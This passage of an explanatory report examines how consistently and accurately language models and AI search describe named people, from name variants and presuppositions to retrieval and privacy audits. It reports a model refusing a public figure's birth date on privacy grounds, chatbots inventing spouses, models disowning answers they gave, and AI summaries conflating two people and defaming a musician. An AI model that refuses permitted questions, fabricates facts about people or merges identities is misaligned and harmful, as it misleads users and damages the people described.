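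They therefore tried having models write their own rewordings before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models got more questions right, but all six also abstained less. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points in right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. For someone as obscure as Corvani, a remedy that makes a model answer more often could mostly add fabrications.

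### Using another name for the same person

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) changed only the name in each question. They built their test, RedirectQA, from Wikipedia's redirects, which, for example, take a reader who types "Jack Back" to the article on the DJ David Guetta. It contains 15,888 pairs of questions, each pair about one fact but with two different names for the subject. The subjects include people and newspapers.

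The 13 models tested were most consistent when only the punctuation, capitals or accents in a name changed. Misspelled and mistaken names reduced consistency more, and alternative names and abbreviations reduced it the most. Initials were especially difficult, while longer versions of a name had less effect, possibly because they contain more clues. Even the stronger models, including GPT-4o-mini, were not fully consistent.

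Pythia-12B, an open-weight model from 2023, gave these answers:

| Fact requested | Under the Wikipedia title | Under another name |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: DJ (right) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (right) |
| Birthplace | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski: actor (wrong) |

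The footballer's case shows that a more formal name doesn't always get a better answer. An employer who copies someone's full legal name from a passport could get a worse answer than one who types the name the person goes by.

In a preliminary test with 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other 23.7% of the time. In nearly half of the pairs, both answers were wrong, which this figure counts as consistent. Of the questions the model answered correctly under the Wikipedia title, it got about 40% wrong under the other name. Current chatbots are far more capable than Pythia-12B, so their rate could be much lower.

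Nishida and colleagues also looked for a cause in models whose training text is public. They counted how often each subject appeared in the text, and how often it appeared under each of its names. Accuracy rose with both counts, and the subject's total count was still related to accuracy after they controlled for the frequency of the particular name. So what a model learns about a subject under one name seems to carry over partly to its other names. The correlations were weak, at no more than about 0.24. When they asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, it scored 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

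If the newspaper item about the charity swim called Corvani "Tess", a model might learn about the swim without connecting it to Teresa. Her short names could also refer to other people, such as a Tommaso Corvani who signs as "T. Corvani". RedirectQA doesn't cover that problem, because its makers removed names that matched more than one subject.

### Asking in another language

Asking in another language can change the name as well as the wording of the question. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found a strong correlation between how well a model connects a subject's names in two languages and how consistently it answers in both. When the model failed to connect the names, it hardly ever recalled facts consistently. Prompts that strengthened the connection made the answers more consistent.

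von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, assembled 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study a related failure, in which a model trained mostly on English can't reliably give in another language what it has learned in English. They compared several kinds of further training. The one that improved consistency most did not carry over to questions that the models answered in their own words, which is how people normally ask a chatbot about someone.

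If a model answers only once in each language, a difference between the answers could come from the language or from random sampling. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reduced this problem by collecting ten answers per fact at each of two temperatures, from four open-weight models. It converted the answers into English, compared how often each one appeared in each language, and found that the models' factual answers were systematically unstable.

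These studies cover facts in general, so they don't give a rate for people.

### Giving only a surname

Some names refer to both a person and a company. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know*, tested six models, all since superseded, on ten such names, including Ford, Disney and Versace. They asked for the date of birth "for X" and then "for a person X". Adding "a person" sometimes led a model to withhold the date, even though it should have made the question clearer.

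When researchers asked for Versace's date of birth, GPT-3.5 gave 2 December 1946, and Gemma, a small Google model, gave 2 October 1955 as the birth date of the designer Gianni Versace. When they asked about "a person Versace", GPT-3.5 replied with a request to specify the person, and Gemma refused on the grounds that sharing the date would violate privacy laws.

Across all ten names, the models treated the name as a person's in 37 of 60 answers without the hint and in 34 with it. The totals are close, but the number of models that did so fell from six to three for Disney and rose from none to two for Boeing. An answer could count even if it gave no date, such as a refusal on privacy grounds, because the counts cover only how the model interpreted the name.

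A full name worked better than the hint. Even with the hint, the model Mixtral still answered that Boeing was a company, not a person. But when the researchers asked about William E. Boeing, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 both gave 1 October 1881 as his date of birth. The bare surname had apparently led models to the company, which is much better known.

Sedova and colleagues then asked the models whether each date they had given was the person's date of birth. In 32 of 51 cases, the model denied everything it had said. GPT-3.5 denied all six of its dates, and GPT-4o denied three of its eight. The researchers asked five times and accepted a single "yes" as confirmation, so one unlucky answer can't explain the denials. But they had told the models to answer "no" if they couldn't answer, which probably inflated the number of denials. When they allowed an explanation, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was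 born on 5 December 1901 and then stated that he was born on that date. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm a date may therefore get a "no" even if the model would give the same date in answer to the original question.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten models detect that a question is unclear. It used 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one possible meaning. Some of these were unclear because several people or characters share a name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?"

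Su and Cardie asked language models whether questions were ambiguous, and most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. The models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so part of this success came from a tendency to say "ambiguous". When the researchers asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

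That is far below the one-third rate in *Wrong with Confidence*, which used other models and questions. The newest models Su and Cardie tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations, so current chatbots may ask more often. Still, a user who wants to know whether a name is ambiguous would do well to ask that as a separate question.

### Adding a clue

More context can help a model identify the right person. In July 2026, *A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* applied Li and Shi's method to Jarrett Ye, a developer known for his work on FSRS, an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews. Of 37 models, 14 recognised him from an ordinary description, and 28 did when the description included "the creator of FSRS".

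Fourteen models switched from not recognising Ye to recognising him, and none switched the other way. If switches were equally likely in either direction, all 14 would go the same way only about once in 8,000 tries. The clue clearly affected the answers, but the study covers just one person.

It is less clear whether the models had learned about Ye and needed the clue to find him, or recognised FSRS and attributed what they had learned about the software to the man in the question. NameRank gives no credit for facts that follow from the question, but a model familiar with FSRS can add true details that the question doesn't contain, such as its use in the flashcard program Anki.

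Some evidence supports this second explanation. Thirty-one models recognised FSRS when asked about it directly, but only ten of the answers named Ye. Some of the other answers may have left him out for lack of space. A better check would be to ask about an invented person, or Teresa Corvani, as "the creator of FSRS". If models then described that person's work on flashcards, they would be getting the biography from the clue.

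A clue also helps only if the model recognises it. Ye writes in *NameRank the model knows your project not you* that he also founded Thoughts Memo, a translation group with 140,000 followers on the Chinese site Zhihu. Only ten models recognised the group, and none named him as its founder, so mentioning it would probably have helped less. The name of Corvani's clinic might not help recall at all.

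Ye's own names caused a similar problem. His English name, his Chinese name and his online handle each led some models to recognise him, but few models connected all three without help. Someone who asks about him under one name may miss work that a model associates with another name.

### Questions that assume an answer

The question "Who is Teresa Corvani married to?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that she is married. Words such as "again" and phrases such as "her husband" can also introduce presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that models have difficulty rejecting false presuppositions. If Corvani is single, a correct answer has to reject part of the question, whereas "Is Teresa Corvani married?" can be answered with "no". The two questions have different meanings, so different answers to them don't count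 against a model's paraphrase consistency.

In *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai describes asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the marriage question. Al-Sibai is unmarried, but Gemini named a husband, Ahmad Durak Sibai. He turned out to be a Syrian painter born in 1935 who appears to have died in the 1980s. One of the chatbots also said that a Futurism contributor was married to an Austrian composer who shares the contributor's surname. Married couples often share a surname, so these answers may partly be default guesses based on the name.

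Across several wordings of the question, ChatGPT kept answering that the author Rax King was married to "Levon Honkers". King is married to someone else, and the name is a joke from her social media display name. On the third attempt, ChatGPT added that Honkers had recently turned 44.

ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes refused to discuss people's marriages and sometimes invented a spouse, while Claude generally declined. Al-Sibai also relays the experience of Ben Fritz, an editor at *The Wall Street Journal* who, according to various models, was married to a tennis influencer, a woman in Iowa or a writer he had never met.

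The article gives no counts, and Al-Sibai looked for striking failures, so it can't show how common they are. It also doesn't compare the marriage question with a neutral one. To measure the effect of the presupposition, someone would have to ask both "Who is X married to?" and "Is X married?" many times about the same people, including some who are single.

### Who is asking

Gemini gave Al-Sibai one account of King's relationships, but when King asked about her own marriage, it gave a different one, telling her that she was single. The answers may have differed because of something about the user, but two attempts can also differ by chance.

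Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, ran a larger study of how the user affects a model's answers, with topics instead of named people. They wrote prompts that described 100 fictional users by age, sex, occupation and other background. As each user, they asked 19 models for five facts about each of 15 topics, such as vaccines, inflation and the job market. A program then scored how similar in meaning the answers to different users were, up to a maximum of 1.

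The average similarity was 0.87. Grok-3 scored highest at 0.91 and Mixtral lowest at 0.79. By topic, answers about the job market were the least similar, at 0.79, and those about the leaders of the G7 countries were the most similar, at 0.90. The G7 topic is the closest to questions about people, but heads of government are among the best-documented people alive, so the result may not apply to people who are less well documented.

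These scores don't show how much of the variation came from the user's identity. Each user asked each model about a topic only once, at the model's default temperature, so some of the differences would have appeared if the same user had asked twice. A lower score also doesn't mean that the facts conflict. A nurse might get an answer about hospital vacancies and a lorry driver one about freight jobs, and both answers could be correct.

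The researchers also retried queries that failed and left out those that never produced a valid answer, so their scores can't show whether a model answers one user and refuses another. This could matter for questions about private people, since a model might tell more to someone who claims to be Corvani than to her prospective employer. A direct test would ask a model the same question about the same person many times for each kind of user, then compare the differences between users with the differences between one user's repeated attempts.

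## Does web search make answers about a person stable and correct?

Web search makes answers about well-documented people much more accurate. It helps less with people like Teresa Corvani, who have few pages about them and may share a name with someone who has many. Answers to the same question can still vary between runs, because the search can return different pages and the model can sample different words.

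### Where a search-based answer can vary

When someone asks a chatbot with search who Teresa Corvani is, it typically goes through five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search. If it doesn't, the answer comes from recall.
2. It writes one or more queries, such as "Teresa Corvani" or "Teresa Corvani Hull".
3. A search engine returns a list of results, and the system chooses which pages to read.
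4. The system works out which pages are about the right Teresa Corvani. This may be a separate check or something the model does as it writes.
5. The model writes an answer from the text of those pages.

The first step doesn't always lead to a search. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how visible brands are in AI search, sent the same prompts to four services up to ten times in a row. Across all four, 75% of the answers cited at least one source, but only 42% of ChatGPT's did. The paper attributes this to ChatGPT's tendency not to search when a prompt asks for a definition, and "Who is Teresa Corvani?" is a similar question. The percentages combine many prompts, so they don't show how often ChatGPT searched on one run of a prompt but not on the next.

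Even the same search query can return different pages. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, found noticeable differences between the results of identical queries sent almost simultaneously, and larger differences when the queries were sent a week apart.

The cited sources change a great deal from one answer to the next. In *Don't Measure Once*, two answers to the same prompt on the same day had an average source overlap of 0.32 to 0.43. For example, two answers that each cite five sources and share three would score 0.43. The overlap between answers from different days was in the same range, so most of the variation between days was already present within a single day.

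Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, can vary even more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 pages, but two reports usually shared only one or two. The overlap in the organisations, products and other things they named was 0.12. Agreement was higher for categories with few well-known members. The study used a single, very open prompt, and a question about one person leaves less room for choice.

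### Do different pages explain the different answers?

In one system, they explain almost everything. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, which writes its replies from posts on the discussion site Reddit. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each, with about five hours between runs. For questions from large communities, two runs that used exactly the same posts produced nearly identical text 90% of the time. When the posts differed, that happened once in 8,657 pairs. (Reusing a stored answer would create the same pattern, but Goyal and colleagues state that the system answers each question afresh.)

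Retrieval was less stable for small communities, where two runs used identical posts for 25% of questions, compared with 42% for large communities. If the same is true of people, answers about Corvani would vary more than answers about a celebrity, but nobody has tested this.

*TaxoBench* (2026), which had models organise research papers into categories, also found very little variation between runs when the set of papers was fixed, and more when the models had to find the papers themselves.

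*Ask Again*, by contrast, found that answers were unstable. Its 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity were mostly lists, and two answers from the same service to the same prompt put a different item first 32% of the time. Differences in sources explained little of this variation. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, pairs of ChatGPT answers averaged 0.73, and pairs that used the same query and cited the same websites averaged only 0.82.

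The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Goyal and colleagues could see which posts Reddit Answers had used, while *Ask Again* compared only the websites that the services displayed, so two answers that showed the same websites may have drawn on different pages. ChatGPT may also choose its words more randomly than Reddit Answers does.

*Ask Again* also found that prompts with objective answers scored about 0.2 higher than subjective ones. A question about a date of birth should therefore get steadier answers than a request for the best board games, if the search finds a page with the date.

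### How two people become one

In 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results, wrongly stated that the American humour columnist Dave Barry was dead. As PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* describes, he shared his name with a political activist from Dorchester who had died. The output suggests that the error arose like this:

1. A search for "Dave Barry" matched accurate pages about both men, since all of them contained the name.
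2. The system treated the pages as evidence about one person.
3. The summary took the Pulitzer Prize and the photograph from the columnist and the death from the activist.

The error could have occurred even if every source was correct, so checking each detail separately would not have revealed it, just as it didn't in the biography of Dick Hanley.

After Barry reported the problem, Google's system first removed accurate details of his career but kept the claim that he had died, then replaced his career with the activist's. TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com all handled the question correctly. Google's overview eventually did too. A shared name can therefore lead a system to conflate two people, but some systems avoid this.

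AI summaries of search results can confuse people who share a surname. In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google summary had falsely described him as a sex offender. The summary had mixed his biography with that of another man named MacIsaac, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The Sipekne'katik First Nation, which had read the claims online, cancelled his concert and later apologised. The Canadian Press reported in May 2026, in a story carried by the radio station CKOM, that MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million. No court has ruled on his claims. However, Forrester notes that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

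Reading more pages can increase the risk of including one about the wrong person. Suppose each page that a search returns for "Teresa Corvani" has an independent 10% chance of being about the ceramicist or the rower. A chatbot that reads five pages has a 41% chance of including at least one wrong page, and an agent that reads 20 has an 88% chance. More pages also provide more evidence for telling the women apart, but this helps only if the system uses it.

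Conflation can also occur in some runs and not others. If the search returns the ceramicist's page in three runs out of ten, at most three answers can take the false birthplace of Faenza from that page. A user who asks once and sees "Hull" can't tell that other runs might give Faenza.

One remedy is to settle the person's identity before collecting anything. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that gathers an expert's public work and turns it into instructions for AI agents. The tool first runs one web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If so, it asks the user to choose a person, or stops if no user is present. The check can only separate people whom the search finds, so it would work better for two celebrities with the same name than for three Corvanis. A strict check might also wrongly discard the newspaper item about the charity swim if the item doesn't mention physiotherapy.

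Without such a check, an early guess can steer the rest of the search. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined an agent running Kimi-K2.6 that had to identify someone from a list of clues. One search result mentioned a South Sudanese economist, so the agent put "South Sudanese economist" into its next query. That query returned results about South Sudanese economists, and the agent concluded that they clearly pointed to one man. An agent that starts with the wrong Corvani could collect a lot of consistent evidence about her in the same way.

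### Thirty scholars, from a name and an employer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how well models and agents could profile 30 real people, all consenting first authors from a recent computer-science conference. Each system received only a person's full name and main affiliation. Human reviewers checked every fact it returned and counted a fact as correct only if it was true and about that person.

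The table shows how often each model refused without search, then the share of its stated facts that were right in each mode. A dash means the study gives no result.

| Model | Refused, no search | Right, no search | Right, search | Right, search and reasoning | Right, research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 71% | 92% | – |
| Perplexity | – | – | 53% | – | 54% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 6% | 2% | 57% |
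| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 8% | 10% | 27% |
| DeepSeek (V3; R1 for reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 7% | – | 4% | Refused everyone |
| Meta AI | – | – | – | – | 1% |

Answering from recall, the models got almost nothing right about these scholars. Only Gemini stated any correct facts, and DeepSeek V3 gave answers about all 30 people without a single correct fact.

Search greatly improved GPT-4o's answers but barely improved those of several other models. All the systems searched for the same people, so the difference must come from the models and their search tools. The research agents' results varied just as widely, from 57% for Doubao to 1% for Meta AI.

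Search also removed nearly all the refusals. No model refused anyone in the two ordinary search modes, and among the research agents only Gemini's did. This would have made things worse for some users. Qwen3 Coder declined to profile 29 of the 30 scholars without search, but answered about all of them with it. It made an average of six claims per person, and more than 90% of them were wrong.

Longer profiles were no more reliable. Meta AI's agent made 18 claims per person, the most of any commercial product in the test, and almost all were false. Three doctoral students who did the same task by hand averaged 15 claims in 18 minutes and made no errors.

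Chen and colleagues also built their own agent, IcebergExplorer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it produced about 96 facts per person, 93% of them right, for less than $3. The same model with ordinary search and reasoning had produced 17 facts, 4% of them right. IcebergExplorer keeps track of the person's name and affiliation throughout, so an ambiguous result is less likely to lead the search to someone else. It scores each search result for relevance to the person, rechecks the page's text before accepting it, and updates or deletes earlier facts when new evidence contradicts them.

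These checks address the step where conflation occurs, and they probably account for part of the improvement. But the agent also processed about 565,000 tokens per person, compared with fewer than 4,000 for Gemini's ordinary search.

A long profile can contain several errors even when accuracy is high. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones. With GPT-4.1, IcebergExplorer listed about 101 facts, and about 21 of them were false (79% accuracy).

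Computer scientists are unusually easy to find online, but Chen and colleagues also ran a second test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. IcebergExplorer, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts about themselves. But only 70% of the web addresses passed the check, so a reader who followed the links would often have reached a dead or irrelevant page.

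The second test is the best evidence that search can work for people outside academia, but it is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that about half of their main participants were scholars, whose exposure may be an upper limit. The study also reports averages over several runs, so it doesn't show how much a person's profile changed between runs. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may search considerably better.

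### How much of the problem does search solve?

For famous people, web search removes most errors. OpenAI had models write biographies of notable individuals and used o3, with web access, to check each claim. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that 24.2% of o3's claims and 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's were wrong without search. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that the rates fell to 5.7% and 1.0% with search.

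Notable people may be an unusually easy subject. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations with search available, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The two tests used different prompts and grading, so they are only roughly comparable.

Search can also supply facts too recent to be in any model's training data. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. The best three got 94% to 96% right. When a chatbot found the correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

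Chatbots are likely to make the same kinds of errors about an obscure person as they made in that test. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it found a page on a related subject and answered from that. With Corvani, the first error would mean missing both of her pages, and the second would mean using the ceramicist's. Accuracy was lowest for questions about Hindi news, at 79%, because the chatbots often missed the Hindi article and used an English source instead. The same could happen with a person covered mainly in local or non-English sources.

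Different chatbots also have access to different parts of the web. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Stanford HAI attributes this gap largely to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying. If Corvani's local newspaper blocked one company's software, that company's chatbot might never find the swim, no matter how often a user asked.

Search doesn't reliably help models catch a mistake in the question, either. When the researchers changed one detail in each question to make it false, Grok 4 answered 70% correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 19% correctly. If someone asks when Corvani left her job in Leeds, where she never worked, a model may therefore give a date instead of correcting the mistake.

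The pages a search finds can also be false. In Full Fact's trial, published in August 2026, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, Sadiq Khan. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited links to fake news articles as evidence. A user who saw the links but didn't open them would have trusted the claim more.

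New, accurate pages can fix such errors, and apparently did in several cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash had wrongly stated that the commentator Katie Hopkins was reported to have confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. After Full Fact published its article, the model debunked the claim and referred to the article.

The fact check about Zohran Mamdani had a more mixed result. Grok dropped its false quotation but then denied that he was the mayor of New York. His office is among the easiest facts about him to look up, so a lack of web pages can't explain the error. There was only one answer before publication and one after, so the new error could also be ordinary variation between runs. Of the six errors Full Fact lists from after publication, this is the only new one, and the other five persisted despite the fact checks.

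Fact-checkers write about mayors and well-known commentators, but nobody is likely to publish an article correcting what a chatbot says about a physiotherapist in Hull. The answer about her therefore depends on whether the search finds two obscure pages and links them to her. The user can help by including the name of her clinic. That name may be no use to a model working from recall, but in a search query it could bring up her staff page and leave out the ceramicist.

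## Does a consistent answer show that the model knows the person?

A consistent answer shows only that a model is much more likely to give one reply than any other. The model may have learned something about the person in training, but its answer may also be based only on the name, or be the one that fits most people. Someone who asks ten times where Teresa Corvani was born and gets "Italy" ten times can't tell which explanation is right. Measures of disagreement such as semantic entropy can't distinguish between them either.

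### Four sources of a stable answer

Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, list four ways in which a model can arrive at a correct statement about a person. Each could produce a correct answer about Corvani:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| A memorised record | The training text included her clinic's staff page, and the model answers that she is a physiotherapist. |
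| Inference from cues | Most people called Teresa are women, and the model answers that she is a woman. |
| Facts pieced together | One page lists her among the clinic's staff and another gives the clinic's address. The model answers that she works in Hull, though neither page states it. |
| What is common in the population | Most people are right-handed, and the model answers that she is too. |

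The model could give any of these answers in every run. Staufer and colleagues write that one cannot tell from the output alone which of the four mechanisms produced it. They also report that some readers of their work took a correct output as proof that the model had memorised the fact.

A correct answer is stronger evidence that the model learned a fact when the fact is hard to guess. A model that picks a sex at random is right about half the time, so a correct sex is almost no evidence. One that picks a full date of birth at random is right less than once in 35,000 tries, so a correct date is good evidence that the model learned it somewhere. Checking the model's answer, however, requires already having the true date.

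### Accurate, consistent and uninformative

Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 are right-handed. Model A answers "right-handed" for everyone. Model B has learned the handedness of half the right-handers and half the left-handers, and it answers "right-handed" for everyone else.

| | Right-handers correct | Left-handers correct | Accuracy | Repeat consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% |
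| Model B | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% | 100% |

Model A has no information about any individual, yet it is accurate and perfectly consistent. Model B has learned about 50 people, but its accuracy is only five points higher. Cohen's kappa discounts chance agreement, so it separates the two models much better. Kappa between each model's answers and the truth is 0 for model A and about 0.64 for model B.

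A default can also depend on the name. If 70 out of 100 people with Italian surnames were born in Italy, a model that always answers "Italy" for such names is right 70% of the time, but it is wrong about Corvani every time. It would look well informed next to a model that gives everyone the country's most common birthplace, because most people in England were not born in Italy. The fair comparison is with other people who have Italian surnames.

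### How LMP2 tests a name

Staufer and Morehouse built LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a tool that shows people what a model associates with their names. If Corvani, who has brown eyes, used it to check her eye colour, it would work as follows:

1. She enters her full name, chooses eye colour from a list of 50 features and gives the true value, "brown".
2. The tool takes up to five sentences that express the same fact, such as "Teresa Corvani's eye color is" and "Teresa Corvani has iris color".
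3. It cuts "brown" down to its first two letters, "br", and adds 20 random two-letter beginnings as decoys, such as "ka" and "om". Five sentences with 21 endings each make 105 incomplete sentences.
4. It tells the model that the last word of each sentence is a fragment and asks for the corrected word. For "Teresa Corvani's eye color is br", the model would probably return "brown".
5. It compares the results with those for "This person" in place of her name. This generic-subject baseline reduces the credit for values that the model would give for anyone.
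6. It ranks the values the model returned by how often they appeared and how probable the model found them, with more weight on how often.
7. It calculates a confidence score from the 20 highest-ranked values. The score is close to 1 if one value dominates and close to 0 if several are about equally strong. Below 15%, the tool reports that it found no meaningful associations.

LMP2 adapts an earlier method for open models. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a collection of more than 5,000 test sentences that cover 243 kinds of facts about people. The method measures the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence, such as "Teresa Corvani was born in Hull", and ranks it against versions with other birthplaces, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In tests of 15 models on facts about 200 people, the models had memorised more about people with a larger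 web presence, and larger models had memorised more.

Commercial chat services provide probabilities only for text their models generate, if at all. LMP2 therefore can't score a complete sentence and has to ask the model to finish a fragment.

### A comparison that LMP2 leaves out

WikiMem also compares each person with people who have similar names. In simplified form, the score for a value v is

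score = ln [P(v | name) / P(v | "This person")] − α × (the average of the same logarithm for similar names),

where α sets how much weight the similar names get.

Suppose a model gives "Italy" as a birthplace with a probability of 2% for "This person", 60% for Teresa Corvani, and 57% for similar names such as Teresa Corvini. Dividing the last two probabilities by the first gives ratios of 30 and 28.5, whose logarithms are 3.40 and 3.35. With α at 1, subtracting the second logarithm from the first leaves a score of 0.05, so nearly all of the association came from the sound of the name.

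The score for "Hull" would be different if the model had memorised it. Suppose the probability of "Hull" is 0.1% for "This person", 20% for Corvani and 0.1% for similar names. The first logarithm is then 5.3 and the second is zero, so the score stays at 5.3.

LMP2 keeps only the comparison with "This person", so it can remove associations that are common in the whole population, but not those typical of people with a particular kind of name. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their baseline can't show whether a correct association comes from data about the individual or from many similar cases.

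### Do the first two letters give the answer away?

For some features, the way LMP2 builds decoys may reveal the true answer. It makes each decoy from a consonant and a vowel or from two vowels, so every decoy contains at least one vowel. "Brown", "blue" and "green" all begin with two consonants, so "br", "bl" and "gr" can never be decoys. If a test sentence ends in "bl", the person's true eye colour must begin with those letters, and "blue" is the obvious completion.

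The baseline should correct for much of this, since "This person's eye color is bl" would also lead to "blue". But the ranking gives more weight to how often a value appears than to its probability, so the correction may be incomplete.

Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of decoys from 0 to 50 for the famous people in their study, and the share of facts that counted as memorised stayed between 53% and 54%. Adding decoys therefore made little difference. With no decoys, every fragment came from a true value, so the test doesn't show whether the true letters affect the result. Someone would have to run the audit without those letters to measure their effect.

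The letters aren't enough to guess every feature. In the study of ordinary people described below, the tool supplied the beginning of each true value, yet GPT-4o got the height right in none of 47 attempts and the occupation right in only two of 30. "Ph" could begin "physiotherapist", "photographer" or "pharmacist", while only one common eye colour begins with "bl". Any inflation should therefore be largest for features with few possible values, and GPT-4o did best on those features.

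The hint could also affect comparisons between real and invented people. An invented person has no true values, so presumably all the fragments for an invented name were decoys. Some of the extra confidence about real people could come from the fragments that began a true value.

### Famous people and invented ones

Staufer and Morehouse ran the audit on eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 famous people and 100 synthetic names. Every model's confidence was higher for the famous people than for the synthetic names, with the smallest gaps in Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. The confidence of Ministral 8B, a small open-weight model, was almost nil for every value it gave for the synthetic names.

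For the famous group, high confidence did not reliably mean an answer was right. The table compares average confidence with precision, the share of selected values that matched a true one.

| Model and feature | Confidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sex or gender | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, net worth | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, telephone number | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, date of birth | 0.81 | 0.83 |
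| Gemini Flash 2.0, date of birth | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, sex or gender | 0.33 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o was slightly more confident about net worth than about dates of birth, though almost none of its net worth figures were right. Many models gave "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, as a telephone number, and "ambidextrous" for handedness. Other default answers included "male" for sex, "blonde" for hair colour and, in about 80% of cases, "0" for the number of people someone had killed. Staufer and colleagues found confident defaults most often with invented names, where the model had no other information to use.

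"Ambidextrous" is an odd default because few people are ambidextrous, but a default is the answer the model tends to give when it has no better information, whether or not that answer is common in the population.

Some of the precision figures should be treated with caution. The scoring rejected some reasonable answers, such as GPT-5's "Japan" for the residence of the artist Hokusai, because the record named the town of Uraga. It also accepted values that a program judged similar enough in meaning, so a wrong date could be counted as correct. For GPT-4o's dates of birth, the results table lists a precision of 0.83 but a recall of zero, meaning that the answers covered none of the true dates. By the study's definitions, a matching date should count towards both. This discrepancy matters because the dates are the audit's best evidence of memorisation.

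### What GPT-4o got right about 303 ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries test GPT-4o on their own names. Each chose three features and judged whether the model's top answer was right. It was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 features.

| Feature | People who chose it | Right | Had seen it or put it online |
|---|---|---|---|
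| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Handedness | 17 | 6% | 0% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

The results for some of the 11 features come from very few people. For example, the model correctly gave the number of people the participant had killed for seven of eight participants, presumably by answering zero. For awards received, it gave two right answers out of three.

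The 45% also depends on what people chose to test. Sex, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour made up about a third of the questions but nearly two-thirds of the right answers. On the other questions, GPT-4o was right about 26% of the time, according to the published counts.

Giving everyone the same answer can't explain all of this. Men made up 62% of the participants, so always answering "male" would have been right about 62% of the time if the people who tested this feature were typical of the participants. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time, but it could have done that by guessing from first names alone.

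Participants' answers about their names also suggest that GPT-4o was making inferences. It was right 50.3% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for people who thought it didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%), even though a rare name should make it easier to learn about one particular person, because fewer people share it.

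GPT-4o was right 60.8% of the time about features that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% of the time about the rest. Memorisation could explain this gap, but so could guessing, because sex and native language are often online and also easy to guess from a name. GPT-4o nearly always failed on occupation, which is often online but hard to guess, and on academic degrees. If it had memorised many of the participants' web pages, it should have done better on both.

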